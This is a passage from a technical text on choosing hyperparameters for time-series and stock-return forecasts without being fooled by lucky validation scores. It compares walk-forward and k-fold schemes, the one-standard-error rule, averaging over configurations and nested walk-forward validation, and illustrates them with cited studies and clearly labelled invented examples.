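Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, also found that the validation method with the most accurate error estimates did not always select the best models. They trained neural networks on collections of series and compared validation on later dates with validation on the later dates of series the network had never seen. When 30% of the series were new at test time, validation on later dates estimated error most accurately, but it selected models whose error exceeded the best available by 0.034 on average, compared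 with 0.016 for the best alternative. Typical errors were about 0.86. When the test contained no new series, validation on later dates also had the smallest excess error, 0.012.

These averages come from only 33 selections (11 collections, three repetitions each), so they are rough. They suggest that validation should imitate the model's intended use. Someone who trains one model on 50 shares and will apply it to newly listed ones has a reason to hold out whole shares. This isn't possible with a single price series.

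### When shuffling reverses the ranking

Shuffled k-fold ranks models well only if leakage inflates all their scores about equally. In the 2021 comparison, each label was a single next value, so no two labels overlapped. Readings from a ship show the effect of almost identical neighbouring observations.

Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from its speed, its draught and the weather. They had about 3.9 million readings, taken one second apart. With a random 80/20 split, a random forest had an R² of 0.99 and boosted trees 0.98, while four linear models had 0.71 to 0.80. They also trained on the first 80% of the records and tested on the last 20%. On that test, the random forest, which a researcher relying on the random split would have chosen, did worst,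 with an R² of −0.36. The boosted trees fell to −0.10, while ridge regression, one of the penalised linear models, rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

These data measure fuel use, not prices. Fuel use follows largely from physics, and a linear model can explain most of it, whereas hardly anything explains tomorrow's return. But 20-day labels create a similar problem in a price series if the researcher shuffles the folds.

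Chittamuru and colleagues also tuned their models under three schemes that keep the records in order:

- five-fold cross-validation without shuffling
- an expanding walk-forward scheme that skips the earliest folds
- three separate stretches of the record, each with its first 90% for training and its last 10% for validation

The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that can remove inputs from the model. Under the first two schemes, the search selected lasso penalties between 3.79 and 10. With the three separate stretches, it selected penalties as low as 0.001. The grid ran from 0.001 to 10, so changing the scheme could move the selection from one end to the other. The choice of scheme didn't affect ridge regression, for which the search always selected the strongest penalty on its grid.

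These differences changed the forecasts of boosted trees. With the same inputs and the same final test period, the trees had an R² of 0.69 when the researchers tuned them by walk-forward, 0.33 with the separate stretches and about zero with unshuffled five-fold. Chittamuru and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the scheme, but each search tried only 25 random configurations out of more than 400,000, so luck may have contributed unless all three searches drew the same ones. There was also only one test period. The result is good evidence that the scheme can matter a great deal, though only weak evidence that walk-forward is generally the best.

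### Averaging errors or averaging ranks

Most schemes score each configuration once per fold, and the researcher has to combine the scores. The usual method averages the errors. The alternative ranks the configurations within each fold and averages the ranks, so every fold has the same influence. In this invented five-fold example, the two methods choose different configurations.

| Configuration | Error in each of four quiet folds | Error in a crisis fold | Average error | Average rank |
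|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 1.2 |
| Y | 1.02 | 2.60 | 1.34 | 1.8 |

X wins four of the five folds and so has the better average rank, but Y does well enough on the remaining fold to have the lower average error. Choosing by average rank prevents one extreme period from deciding the result. It also counts a tiny lead in a quiet year the same as a large lead in a crisis, which is a mistake if crisis losses are what matter.

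Hit rates weight every day equally, so there is less need to protect against extreme days, and ranks mainly discard information about the size of each lead. Ranks also depend on which other configurations are on the grid. If ten nearly identical configurations slightly outperform another in one fold, that other configuration drops to 11th place.

In the 2021 comparison, it made little difference whether models were chosen by average error or by rank. Over all series, the typical loss changed by at most 0.03 points for any scheme, and averaging errors found the best model slightly more often. On short series, using ranks helped some schemes and hurt others.

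| Scheme, short series | Loss with average error | Loss with average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked k-fold with gaps | 1.28% | 1.19% |
| Shuffled k-fold | 1.30% | 1.21% |
| Blocked k-fold | 1.34% | 1.38% |
| Expanding walk-forward | 1.39% | 1.44% |
| Expanding walk-forward, earliest folds dropped | 1.39% | 1.30% |

Cerqueira and colleagues point to the last two rows, where dropping the earliest folds seems to improve walk-forward on short series, and suggest that those folds are unrepresentative. With ten blocks and 700 observations, the first model trains on only 70, which favours simple models. Averaging ranks gives the first fold as much influence as the last.

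But dropping the folds helped only with average ranks, where it lowered the loss from 1.44% to 1.30%. With average errors, the loss was 1.39% either way. Even the improvement with average ranks may be chance, since it is small for 371 series whose losses vary by several points. On the longer series, dropping the folds raised the loss from 0.24% to 0.30% with average errors, probably because the early models there had enough training data for their scores to be useful. A walk-forward scheme that starts with 500 of 1,000 days already avoids the problem of too little early training data.

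### K-fold against the most recent data

In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of choosing hyperparameters for forecasts of US industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and an interest-rate spread. They forecast up to 24 months ahead, for every month from 1980 to 2017. Every two years they chose the hyperparameters again, either by five-fold cross-validation on all the data up to that date or by scoring configurations only on the most recent 25% of those data.

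For linear models, they compared both methods with the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. Five-fold cross-validation did about as well. Selection on the most recent quarter lowered the out-of-sample R² by 1.35 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.80. The loss was clearer for models that used only a series' own past, at 1.26 points with a standard error of 0.41. Across a wider set of models, five-fold was at least as good for almost every variable and horizon.

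For production, unemployment and the spread, the shortfall came mainly from recessions. Smaller models tended to do better while the economy was growing, and larger ones during recessions. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues argue that recent data help a forecaster follow gradual change but make the choice of model vulnerable to a sudden switch. Five-fold cross-validation averages over the whole history, including earlier recessions.

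This result is often relevant to the argument over walk-forward, but k-fold and the holdout differ in more than the order of the data, since k-fold scores all the months and the holdout only a quarter of them. The ten-scheme comparison is a fairer test of order, because its expanding walk-forward scheme scored nine tenths of the data and trained only on the past. That scheme's typical loss was 0.28%, compared with 0.29% for blocked k-fold. Much of k-fold's advantage over a holdout therefore seems to come from scoring more of the history, and a walk-forward scheme with many folds can get most of that benefit too.

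### Simulated markets

A researcher can simulate as many price histories as they want and know which patterns in them are real. In *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (2024), Arian, Norouzi and Seco simulated markets with changing volatility, price jumps and switches between regimes. They concluded that combinatorial purged cross-validation guarded best against overfitting and that walk-forward was notably weak.

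One of their measures was the probability of backtest overfitting, the estimated chance that the in-sample winner falls below the median of all configurations out of sample. A low value means the winner usually stays in the better half. Unlike the loss in the 2021 comparison, this probability doesn't show how far the winner falls short of the best configuration.

The ranking of the schemes can also depend on the simulated process. In the earlier two-regime example, using 20 past days beats using 5 by 2 points in regime B. Regime A replaces it on day 701, and using 5 past days then beats using 20 by 2 points. The holdout therefore favours 5 past days, while blocked 5-fold favours 20. Suppose a simulation continues this history and switches regimes at random, with A making up 30% of days in the long run. The typical length of a regime then determines which choice is better for the next 250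 days.

| Average length of A and B | Expected share of A | Better configuration | Scheme that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 140 days | 41% | 20 past days, by 0.3 points | Blocked 5-fold |
| 600 and 1,400 days | 83% | 5 past days, by 1.3 points | Holdout |

Both simulations have the same regimes in the same long-run proportions. How long the regimes last is a chosen setting, and changing it reverses the result.

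Most simulated regimes also return, which makes old data useful again and favours schemes that cover the whole history. In a real market, traders may exploit a pattern until it disappears permanently. A simulation in which patterns fade this way would be a harder test for combinatorial schemes. Arian and colleagues' finding is good evidence for markets that resemble their simulations, but no one can check how closely a particular share resembles them.

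### The dispute between walk-forward and k-fold

Supporters of walk-forward want a test that resembles trading. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) calls it the gold standard and credits Robert Pardo with the idea that a strategy should succeed repeatedly under different market conditions, not just in one lucky backtest. It cites the simulations by Arian and colleagues but still describes walk-forward as the industry standard for realistic simulation. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) accepts a strategy only if it continues to perform well as the test window moves through time. Its procedure adds a purge gap before each test window and requires the strategy to pass in a majority of windows. A strategy fails if its result in any window is catastrophic, however good its average is.

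Supporters of k-fold and its purged versions reply that history provides only one sequence of days. According to the encyclopedia article *Purged cross-validation*, walk-forward keeps the days in order but evaluates a model on that single sequence. A configuration can suit it by luck. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) rejects ordinary k-fold as well, because of leakage and the dependence between days. It uses a combinatorial scheme instead, to test its trading programs in many market situations and estimate the probability of overfitting.

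When the goal is to choose a configuration, much of the disagreement is about whether the older data still rank the configurations correctly. To see how much the older data need to help, suppose one configuration now leads another by one percentage point and will keep that lead next year, and the two make different forecasts on 20% of days.

1. Walk-forward scores days 501–1,000. The two configurations disagree on 100 of them, and the better one gets 5 more days right on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. It comes out ahead 69% of the time.
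2. Blocked 5-fold scores all 1,000 days. If the lead was also one point in the older half, the better configuration gets 10 more days right, with a standard deviation of about 14. It comes out ahead 76% of the time.
3. If the two were equally good in the older half, the expected margin falls back to 5 days but the standard deviation is still 14. The better configuration now comes out ahead only 64% of the time.

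The schemes do equally well when the lead in the older half was about 0.4 points, or two fifths of the present lead. Scoring the older half therefore helps if the same configuration was better then by more than that. The calculation ignores differences in training data. The researcher can't observe the true leads, and the scores are too noisy to show which scheme is better, so the choice has to rest on a judgement about the market.

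Blocked k-fold is the better choice when the market seems stable, or when its regimes tend to return and the next one is hard to predict. It also helps with a history of a few hundred days, because the first walk-forward models would have very little to train on. It needs purging when labels reach several days ahead. Combinatorial purged cross-validation suits the same conditions but requires fitting many more models.

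Walk-forward is the better choice after a lasting change, such as a new trading rule on the exchange or other traders discovering a pattern. It also suits a strategy whose trades depend on the positions it already holds, because the order of the days then affects the profit. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* warns that positions carried over from the training window can make the test results look too good, so the simulation has to reset them at the start of each test window.

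## How can the search be made less prone to pick a lucky configuration?

The best score on a grid is inflated by s × m_N on average, where s is the standard error of one score and m_N grows slowly with N, the number of configurations. Cutting a grid from 100 independent configurations to 10 lowers the inflation from 2.5 to 1.5 standard errors. Keeping all 100 and halving s lowers it to 1.25 of the original standard errors. With 250 validation days, the inflation is 7.9 points for the original grid, 4.9 with 10 configurations, and 4.0 with all 100 and half the standard error.

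Trimming helps even less if the configurations are similar. In the no-signal simulations of *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, a grid of 100 similar configurations amounted to no more independent tries than a grid of 25. In a search over independent inputs, however, the best in-sample result kept rising with the number of tries. Dropping every second penalty strength therefore achieves little, and dropping whole sets of candidate inputs reduces the role of luck more, though it may also remove a real improvement.

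### More validation data and repeated splits

In the experiment on 14,400 searches, Schneider and colleagues also measured how resampling affects the final result. The table gives their fitted averages for XGBoost with 500 rows and accuracy as the metric.

| Resampling | Fits per configuration | Winner's score too high by | Test regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 80/20 split | 1 | 4.2 points | 1.5 points |
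| Five random 80/20 splits | 5 | 2.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 5-fold | 5 | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 5-fold, repeated five times | 25 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |

Five-fold does slightly better than five random splits for the same number of fits, because random splits score some rows more than once and miss about a third of them, whereas 5-fold scores every row once. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) derived the variance of a score in large samples. Compared with 5-fold, the variance is 5 times as large for a single 20% holdout and 1.8 times as large for five random holdouts. Repeating 5-fold doesn't lower the variance in this theory, so the extra gain in the table's last row probably comes from averaging over more fitted models, which matters in small samples.

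A researcher can repeat blocked 5-fold cross-validation on a price series, shifting the block boundaries each time, for example by 40 days. Averaging the results reduces the effect of where the boundaries fall, but most of the noise remains because every repeat is scored on the same 1,000 days.

Other shares can supply new data. Suppose the model forecasts 20 shares, and hits on any two shares on the same day have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average hit rate is then 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24 times that of one share, which roughly halves the standard error. Adding more shares helps little because their hits on the same days are also correlated. *MetaARIMA* (2026) measures the error of each configuration of ARIMA, a standard time-series model, on many series and uses those errors to choose configurations for a new series. This works only if the configurations that suit one series also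 suit the others.

### Scores smoother than the hit rate

A hit rate counts a barely positive forecast the same as a confident one. In their 2010 grid-search experiment, Cawley and Talbot used a smoothed error rate, mainly to make their plots clearer. It is the average over all cases of

(1 − y × tanh(γ × f))/2,

where y is +1 or −1 for the true class, f is the model's output, and γ sets how quickly the score moves from 0 to 1. With their γ of 8, an output of 0.05 counts as 0.31 of an error if its sign is right and 0.69 if it is wrong. A confident output counts as nearly 0 or nearly 1.

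Smoothing can help a lot if a model's output is larger on the days when it has skill. Suppose a configuration is right 60% of the time on one day in ten and 50% on the rest, and its output is close to zero on the days without skill. Its overall hit rate is 51%, about 0.3 standard errors above chance on 250 days. A score that ignores the 225 days without skill uses only 25 days, but the hit rate on those days is ten percentage points above chance, or about one standard error. If the size of the output is unrelated to skill, weighting days by it discards most of the data without any benefit.

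Log loss also uses predicted probabilities. In several of the public tuning collections that Schneider and colleagues reanalysed, tuning on accuracy was more prone to overtuning than tuning on log loss, though their designed experiment gave the mixed result described earlier. Because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, a few bad weeks can decide how the configurations rank.

### The artificial jackknife

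Pellegrino proposed a way to get many versions of one time series without cutting it or changing its order. The method works as follows.

1. Replace d randomly chosen observations with missing values.
2. Fit the configuration on the early part of the series and measure its errors on the later part, period by period.
3. Restore the data, delete a different random set, and repeat many times.
4. Average the errors and choose the configuration with the lowest average.

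If each version's error has the same variance, the average of the errors has at most that variance. Because the versions share most of their data, averaging reduces the variance far less than it would with independent samples.

Pellegrino tested the artificial jackknife on weekly returns of 19 exchange rates, selecting hyperparameters on data from 2000 and 2001 and measuring realised errors from 2002 to 2020. The test used two penalised linear models, one using past returns and the other past forecast errors. Compared with an ordinary expanding evaluation, the artificial jackknife reduced the mean squared gap between estimated and realised error by 7% for the first model and 11% for the second. Deleting contiguous blocks instead made the gap larger than under the ordinary evaluation.

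These figures measure how well the method predicted the errors of all candidates, and are weak evidence of whether it chose a better one. For the model of past returns, errors were lowest in the same region of strong penalties under every method.

The method also needs a model that accepts missing values, and it suits a panel of series better than a single share. Pellegrino avoids deletions that leave a period with no data. With only one series, every deletion does that, so the rule for choosing d doesn't work.

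### The one-standard-error rule

The one-standard-error rule selects the simplest configuration whose score is within one standard error of the best. Breiman and colleagues introduced it in 1984 for choosing the size of decision trees. The invented hit rates below illustrate the rule for blocked 5-fold cross-validation on 1,000 days of data, with only tree depth varied.

| Depth | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average | Standard error |
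|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 53.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 53.5 | 55.0 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 1.25 |

1. Depth 3 has the best average, 52.7%.
2. Its five scores have a standard deviation of 2.61 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 1.17.
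3. The threshold is 52.7 − 1.17, or about 51.5%.
4. Depths 2, 3 and 4 are above it. Depth 2 is the simplest of them, so the researcher chooses depth 2.

With several hyperparameters, "simplest" needs a definition before the search starts. *Correlated Random Coefficient Distributions in Linear Panel Models* (2026) takes the candidates within one standard error, keeps those with the most smoothing, and then picks the one with the fewest terms. A price forecaster could rank candidates by depth first and penalty second. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) needs no such ranking because it chooses the candidate with the lowest sum of estimated loss and one standard error. The equivalent for hit rates is to choose the highest average minus one standard error, which again selects depth 3 in the table.

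The rule doesn't account for all configurations being scored on the same days. Fold 3 was bad for every depth, so it raises the standard error of depth 3 but gives little evidence about whether depth 3 beats depth 2. Depth 3's lead over depth 2 in the five folds is 1.5, 1.0, −0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points, which averages 0.7 with a standard error of only 0.34. By this measure depth 3 is clearly ahead, and the researcher would keep it. *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics study, adopted a modified rule for this reason, after the original selected models with far too few resonances.

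Chen and Yang (2021), in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, tested the original rule on penalised linear regressions. The rule's estimate of the standard error was sometimes twice the true value and sometimes less than half. The rule was usually better at identifying which inputs belonged in the model, but it often predicted worse. On two real datasets, the model with the lowest cross-validation error predicted better than the rule's choice in 52% to 59% of random splits. In low-dimensional simulations with the weakest effects and the most noise, the two methods predicted about equally well, and the lowest-error model was better 42% to 58% of the time.

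The rule can also be much more cautious than it sounds. In one simulation, *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019) found that the rule chose about the same penalty as tuning for a training set with 23% of the data.

On daily returns, a large part of the grid scores within one standard error of the best configuration. Suppose 100 configurations have no skill and their scores on 1,000 days have a correlation of 0.68. The standard error is 1.6 points, and about 23 configurations will score within that distance of the best. The researcher then takes the simplest of the 23, so the choice depends mostly on how simple the grid's simplest configurations are. That is reasonable if simple models are a sensible starting point for returns, but the validation data contribute little to the choice.

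### The middle of a broad region

A search on few validation points often finds sharp peaks where one configuration scores well and its neighbours don't. *Stable Bayesian optimization* attributes such peaks to limited data and warns that the search tends to converge on them. A simple precaution is to average each configuration's score with those of its neighbours on the grid and pick the highest average. If the error surface is flat, Pellegrino suggests looking at the whole grid and choosing the point where the flat part begins.

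In Cawley and Talbot's experiment with 256 validation points, the settings the search selected were scattered across a broad region of good settings, so even those far from the optimum did well.

A broad region is much weaker evidence that the model has skill, because neighbouring configurations make similar forecasts, so a lucky configuration will often have lucky neighbours. If nine neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the standard error by less than 5%. *Mitigating Return Drag and Regime Whipsaws in Sector Rotation* (2026) tried nine configurations of a trading strategy over 65 months and argues that its chosen one is not fragile because it sits on the edge of a wide plateau. But it also estimated the probability of backtest overfitting on these nine configurations and treats the result as a warning against selecting by score.

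### Keeping a default unless it is clearly beaten

A researcher can name a default configuration before the search and replace it only if another beats it by a set margin. *NOMADD* (2026), a method for adapting classifiers to drifting data, always includes the unadapted model among the candidates. It scores them on the last three training periods, each time rebuilding everything from earlier data only. If fewer than two such periods exist, it caps the adaptation at a quarter of full strength.

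*Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) describes two conventions for a choice similar to setting the margin by which a challenger must beat the default. One is one standard error, as in Breiman's rule, and the other is about 1.6, which corresponds to a one-sided 5% test. Both suit a comparison between two models but are too small when the challenger is the best of 100 configurations. With the correlation of 0.68, and if no configuration has any skill, the winner's lead over the default would exceed 1.6 standard errors of the gap in well over half of all searches. Keeping such false replacements to 5% takes a margin of about three standard errors, which is over seven points on 250 days and nearly four on 1,000. Hardly any real improvement in forecasting daily returns is that large, so the default would almost always stay.

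How well this policy works depends on the default. In the earlier example, where 100 configurations had true hit rates spread around 51%, the winner averaged 51.8%, so choosing by score was better than choosing at random despite the noise. A default does better than the winner only if it is in roughly the best fifth of the grid, so there should be outside evidence for it, such as results on other shares or from earlier years.

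Using default values for some hyperparameters can also shrink the search. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) tunes some hyperparameters on a validation set and leaves others at the values suggested by the methods' original authors.

### Averaging over configurations

Nobody has to choose a single configuration. The researcher can fit all 100, average their predicted probabilities for each day, and forecast "up" if the average is above 50%. For numerical forecasts scored by squared error, an exact identity shows the benefit:

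error of the average forecast = average error − spread of the forecasts,

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the individual forecasts from their average. Suppose two configurations forecast returns of 0.3% and −0.1%, and the actual return is 0.2%. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, with an average of 0.05. The average forecast is 0.1%, and its squared error is 0.01. The difference, 0.04, is the spread.

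The average is therefore never worse than a typical configuration by this measure, but it can be worse than the best. Averaging helps most when the configurations' forecasts disagree, and those of neighbours on a grid rarely do. *MetaARIMA* therefore favours configurations whose errors across many series have a low correlation with those of the configurations already selected. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) reports a forecasting contest in which a team combined an ARIMA model with two versions of boosted trees. The combination had a total error of 210, about 2% lower than the 214 for ARIMA, the best single model. The boosted trees had errors of 221 and 222. These three models differ more than most points on a grid do.

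Averaging all 100 configurations also removes the selection bias, because the researcher picks nothing. The average has one validation score with the ordinary standard error. Averaging only the ten best brings much of the bias back. If the configurations are independent and have no skill, the ten best individual scores are still about 1.7 standard errors too high on average, compared with 2.5 for the winner alone. Poor configurations count in the full average too, so the researcher has to restrict the grid to sensible values beforehand.

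A Bayesian model averages with weights. It gives every configuration a prior weight, multiplies this by how probable the configuration made the observed data, and averages the forecasts with the resulting weights. This is called integrating the hyperparameters out. A simplified calculation for the running example shows how little 250 days can say. Suppose each configuration assigns a probability of 52% to its own forecast every day. The winner got 142 days right and the first configuration 130. With equal prior weights, the winner's weight is larger by a factor of

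(0.52/0.48)^12 ≈ 2.6.

A grid search gives the winner all the weight.

Cawley and Talbot recommend integrating hyperparameters out for very small datasets, which means averaging over their possible values instead of choosing one. Choosing the single setting that makes the training data most probable doesn't give the same protection against overfitting. When they chose settings this way for Gaussian process classifiers on the "heart" data, the flexible classifier made the training data more probable than the simple one did, but its test error was higher (19.8% compared with 16.7%). Schneider and colleagues consider the fully Bayesian treatment impractical for most modern models because of the computing and modelling work involved.

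### Stopping the search early

Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Overfitting in Bayesian Optimization*, found that validation scores can keep improving when test results don't, especially on small datasets, and proposed stopping the search earlier. Their method uses the Bayesian search model to bound how much improvement is still possible at each step, and stops when this bound falls below a threshold based on the noise in the cross-validation score. The later version, *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022), argues that improvements smaller than the difference between validation error and true error aren't worth pursuing.

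In the 2025 reanalysis, Schneider and colleagues compared a Bayesian search with and without this early-stopping rule, using 5-fold cross-validation and ROC AUC. Where overtuning occurred, early stopping reduced its relative size by about 24%. They call the benefit small and suggest that 5-fold cross-validation had already removed much of the problem. The rule also depends on an estimate of the noise, and there is no unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score.

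With daily returns, the rule would probably stop the search almost at once, because the possible improvements are smaller than the noise from the start. On an ordinary grid, the order of the configurations is arbitrary, so stopping early just means using a smaller grid.

### Reshuffled splits

Researchers usually score all configurations on the same split. Nagler and colleagues instead drew a new random split for each configuration. With a fixed split, one unlucky draw can make a whole region of good settings look bad, whereas with reshuffling some of those settings get a luckier draw. In their simulations, reshuffling helped when the true differences between settings were small and the noise in the scores of neighbouring settings was only weakly correlated.

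Reshuffling also makes configurations harder to compare. Wager showed that the largest part of the error in cross-validation is the same for every model and cancels when two models are compared on the same data, and reshuffling removes much of that cancellation. For the two configurations that disagree on 40 of 250 validation days, the standard error of the gap would rise from 2.5 points to about 4.1 if each were validated on its own random quarter of 1,000 days.

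The effect of reshuffling depends on the setting. Over all searches in the 2025 reanalysis, it raised the odds of overtuning by about 4% and its size by 5%. With a single holdout and ROC AUC, it lowered both by nearly a quarter and reduced test regret by 0.6 points, even though the winner's score became 5.5 points more inflated. Nagler and colleagues found that reshuffling had almost no effect with 5-fold cross-validation and usually did harm with log loss on small samples.

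Reshuffled holdout often performed nearly as well as ordinary 5-fold cross-validation with a fifth as many model fits. This helps when models are slow to train, but a small tree model fits 1,000 days of data so quickly that the researcher may as well use 5-fold.

### Bayesian optimisation

A Bayesian search smooths the scores, which may make it respond less to noise. Schneider and colleagues compared two such programs, HEBO and SMAC3, with random search over 250 configurations. HEBO and SMAC3 raised the odds of any overtuning by 9% and 21%, respectively, but reduced its relative size by about a quarter. HEBO's final choice was also better than random search's by 0.2 points of AUC, while SMAC3's was no better.

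These programs still returned the configuration with the best observed score. In a 2018 study of 118 datasets, Lévesque got better results by returning the one with the best predicted score. Lévesque also tried reserving separate data for the final choice, but this made results worse because it left less data for the search.

### What changes when the data are in time order

Repeated shuffled k-fold and reshuffled splits both assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the rows is equally probable. Nagler and colleagues assumed independent rows in their theory and tested reshuffling only on tabular data. A researcher could reshuffle a price series by drawing a random cut-off date for each configuration, but then one configuration might be scored on a calm year and another on a crash, and the difference between the years would affect their ranking.

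The one-standard-error rule and early stopping both use standard errors that treat the folds as repeated measurements of one fixed quantity. In a changing market, fold scores also vary because market conditions differ between folds. This makes the standard error larger, which lets more configurations through and favours simpler models. Comparing configurations fold by fold removes the changes that affect them all equally, but not those that favour one over another. *Choosing between AR(1) and VAR(1) models in typical psychological applications* examined the one-standard-error rule on time-series models, though for estimating parameters rather than forecasting. The rule helped when the complex model predicted better but had less accurate parameter estimates. In other cases, its preference for simplicity could lead to the wrong model.

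The artificial jackknife keeps the days in order, but its theory assumes one fixed relationship with independent errors. Averaging all configurations with equal weights, or using a default set in advance, does not require this assumption because neither method uses past scores to choose a configuration. Both still depend on how well the grid or the default suits future market conditions.

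## How can the chosen model's accuracy be estimated honestly?

A configuration chosen for its high score needs a second evaluation, on days not used to choose it. Cawley and Talbot state that selecting hyperparameters is part of fitting a model, so the researcher must repeat the selection every time the model is fitted to a new sample. In a walk-forward test, the penalty strength and coefficients of a model that forecasts day 900 must depend only on what a trader knew before that day. The rule also covers decisions made outside the software, because if the researcher chose the inputs or the range of the grid after studying all 1,250 days, the later days have already influenced the model.

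### What happens when the search comes first

Cawley and Talbot tested a common shortcut on 13 datasets, using a model with two hyperparameters. They chose the hyperparameters once, on all the data, and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings. For comparison, they also ran ten-fold cross-validation in which they chose the hyperparameters separately in each fold, using only that fold's training data.

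The shortcut gave the lower error estimate on all 13 datasets. The gap was largest on the "breast cancer" data, at 1.2 percentage points (26.3% compared with 27.5%). On "thyroid" the estimates were 3.7% and 4.3%. Two of the 13 gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

A grid search on prices can overstate accuracy by more than this. If the researcher uses the same folds for the search and the evaluation, the evaluation only repeats the winning configuration's search score. For 100 configurations without skill on 1,000 validation days, that score is on average 2.2 to 4.0 percentage points too high, depending on how similar the configurations are.

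The bias also distorts comparisons between methods. Cawley and Talbot examined another protocol, popular at the time, in which researchers select hyperparameters on the first five of up to 100 splits of a dataset, then use the median of the five values for every split. They compared three classifiers that performed almost equally well when hyperparameters were selected afresh on every split. When they used the median protocol for only one of the three, it scored significantly better than the other two.

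Part of the advantage came from test cases that had already been used to select the hyperparameters. But the bias remained in a repeat of the experiment on artificial data with no overlap between samples, so reused test cases don't fully explain it. The protocol uses the median of five noisy selections, which is less noisy than any one of them, so it measures how well the model does with better hyperparameters than a user with one dataset could find.

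A biased protocol helps noisy selection methods most. In another experiment, one classifier chose its hyperparameters by averaging over a varying number of random validation splits. With five splits or fewer, it did clearly worse than its rivals under the honest protocol, but the median protocol hid most of this weakness. A price forecaster who compares boosted trees with a linear model under a biased protocol may therefore prefer whichever model has the less reliable hyperparameter search.

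### Nested walk-forward validation, step by step

Nested validation follows the rule by running the whole search inside each training portion of an outer evaluation. Here, the outer evaluation is an expanding walk-forward with four 125-day blocks, starting at day 751.

1. The researcher sets aside days 751–875 as the first outer block. The first search may use only days 1–750.
2. Within those days, the researcher scores all 100 configurations on three inner blocks, days 376–500, 501–625 and 626–750. Each model trains on all the days before its block. This takes 300 fits.
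3. The configuration with the highest hit rate over the 375 inner validation days wins.
4. The researcher refits the winner on days 1–750 and forecasts days 751–875.
5. Everything moves forward by 125 days. The second search uses days 1–875, with inner blocks starting at days 501, 626 and 751, and its winner forecasts days 876–1,000. The third and fourth searches follow the same pattern.
6. The researcher adds up the correct forecasts in the four outer blocks and divides by 500.

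The results below are invented.

| Outer block | Winning configuration (depth, penalty, past days) | Inner hit rate | Outer days right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 751–875 | 2, 10, 10 | 55.7% | 66 of 125 |
| 876–1,000 | 3, 10, 10 | 56.0% | 62 of 125 |
| 1,001–1,125 | 3, 10, 10 | 54.9% | 65 of 125 |
| 1,126–1,250 | 1, 100, 20 | 54.7% | 64 of 125 |

The winning settings averaged 55.3% accuracy in the searches, but the procedure correctly predicted 257 of the 500 outer days, or 51.4%. The 3.9-point difference is a rough measure of the selection bias, though it also includes the effect of any change in the market.

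Days 751–875 are an outer block in the first round and inner validation data in the second. Reusing them is legitimate because their forecasts were final before any search used their outcomes, and a trader would also learn from those outcomes afterwards. With 20-day labels, the researcher has to purge at the boundaries of both the inner and outer blocks.

The four searches take 1,200 inner fits and the winners take four refits, but many of these fits are identical. For example, the first two searches both score days 501–625 with models trained on days 1–500. A researcher who stores the forecasts needs only 601 different fits. Nesting takes more fits with ordinary k-fold. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, count K² × C + K + 1 fits for K folds and C configurations, including the final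 model, which is 10,011 for ten folds and 100 configurations. Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often use a single holdout for the inner part to save computing. With models as small as these, the saving hardly justifies the noisier choice of configuration.

Nesting removes the selection bias but adds no new days, so the estimate is still imprecise. A hit rate on 500 days has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 56%. The hit rates for individual outer blocks are even less precise, because a hit rate on 125 days has a standard error of 4.5 points. They range from 49.6% to 52.8% in the table, a smaller spread than chance alone would usually produce.

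### What the estimate describes

Three different configurations produced the 51.4%, so it isn't the hit rate of any one of them. Tsamardinos and his co-authors explain that cross-validation measures a learning method, not the particular model it finally produces. In nested validation, the method is the whole routine of searching a grid, picking the winner and refitting it. The 51.4% estimates how well this routine does when repeated every 125 days. Li makes the same point about walk-forward tests, which can include the tuning as well as the forecasting.

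To get a model for day 1,251, the researcher runs the routine once more, with days 876–1,250 as the inner validation days, and refits the winning configuration on all 1,250 days. That configuration may not appear in the table, but the estimate still applies to it as long as the market doesn't change and the routine works about as well with slightly more data.

Picking the configuration that did best in the outer blocks would be a mistake, because that would be a new selection based on only 125 days per candidate, and the outer data could no longer give an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Taking a vote among the four winners would also change the procedure, so the 51.4% wouldn't apply to it.

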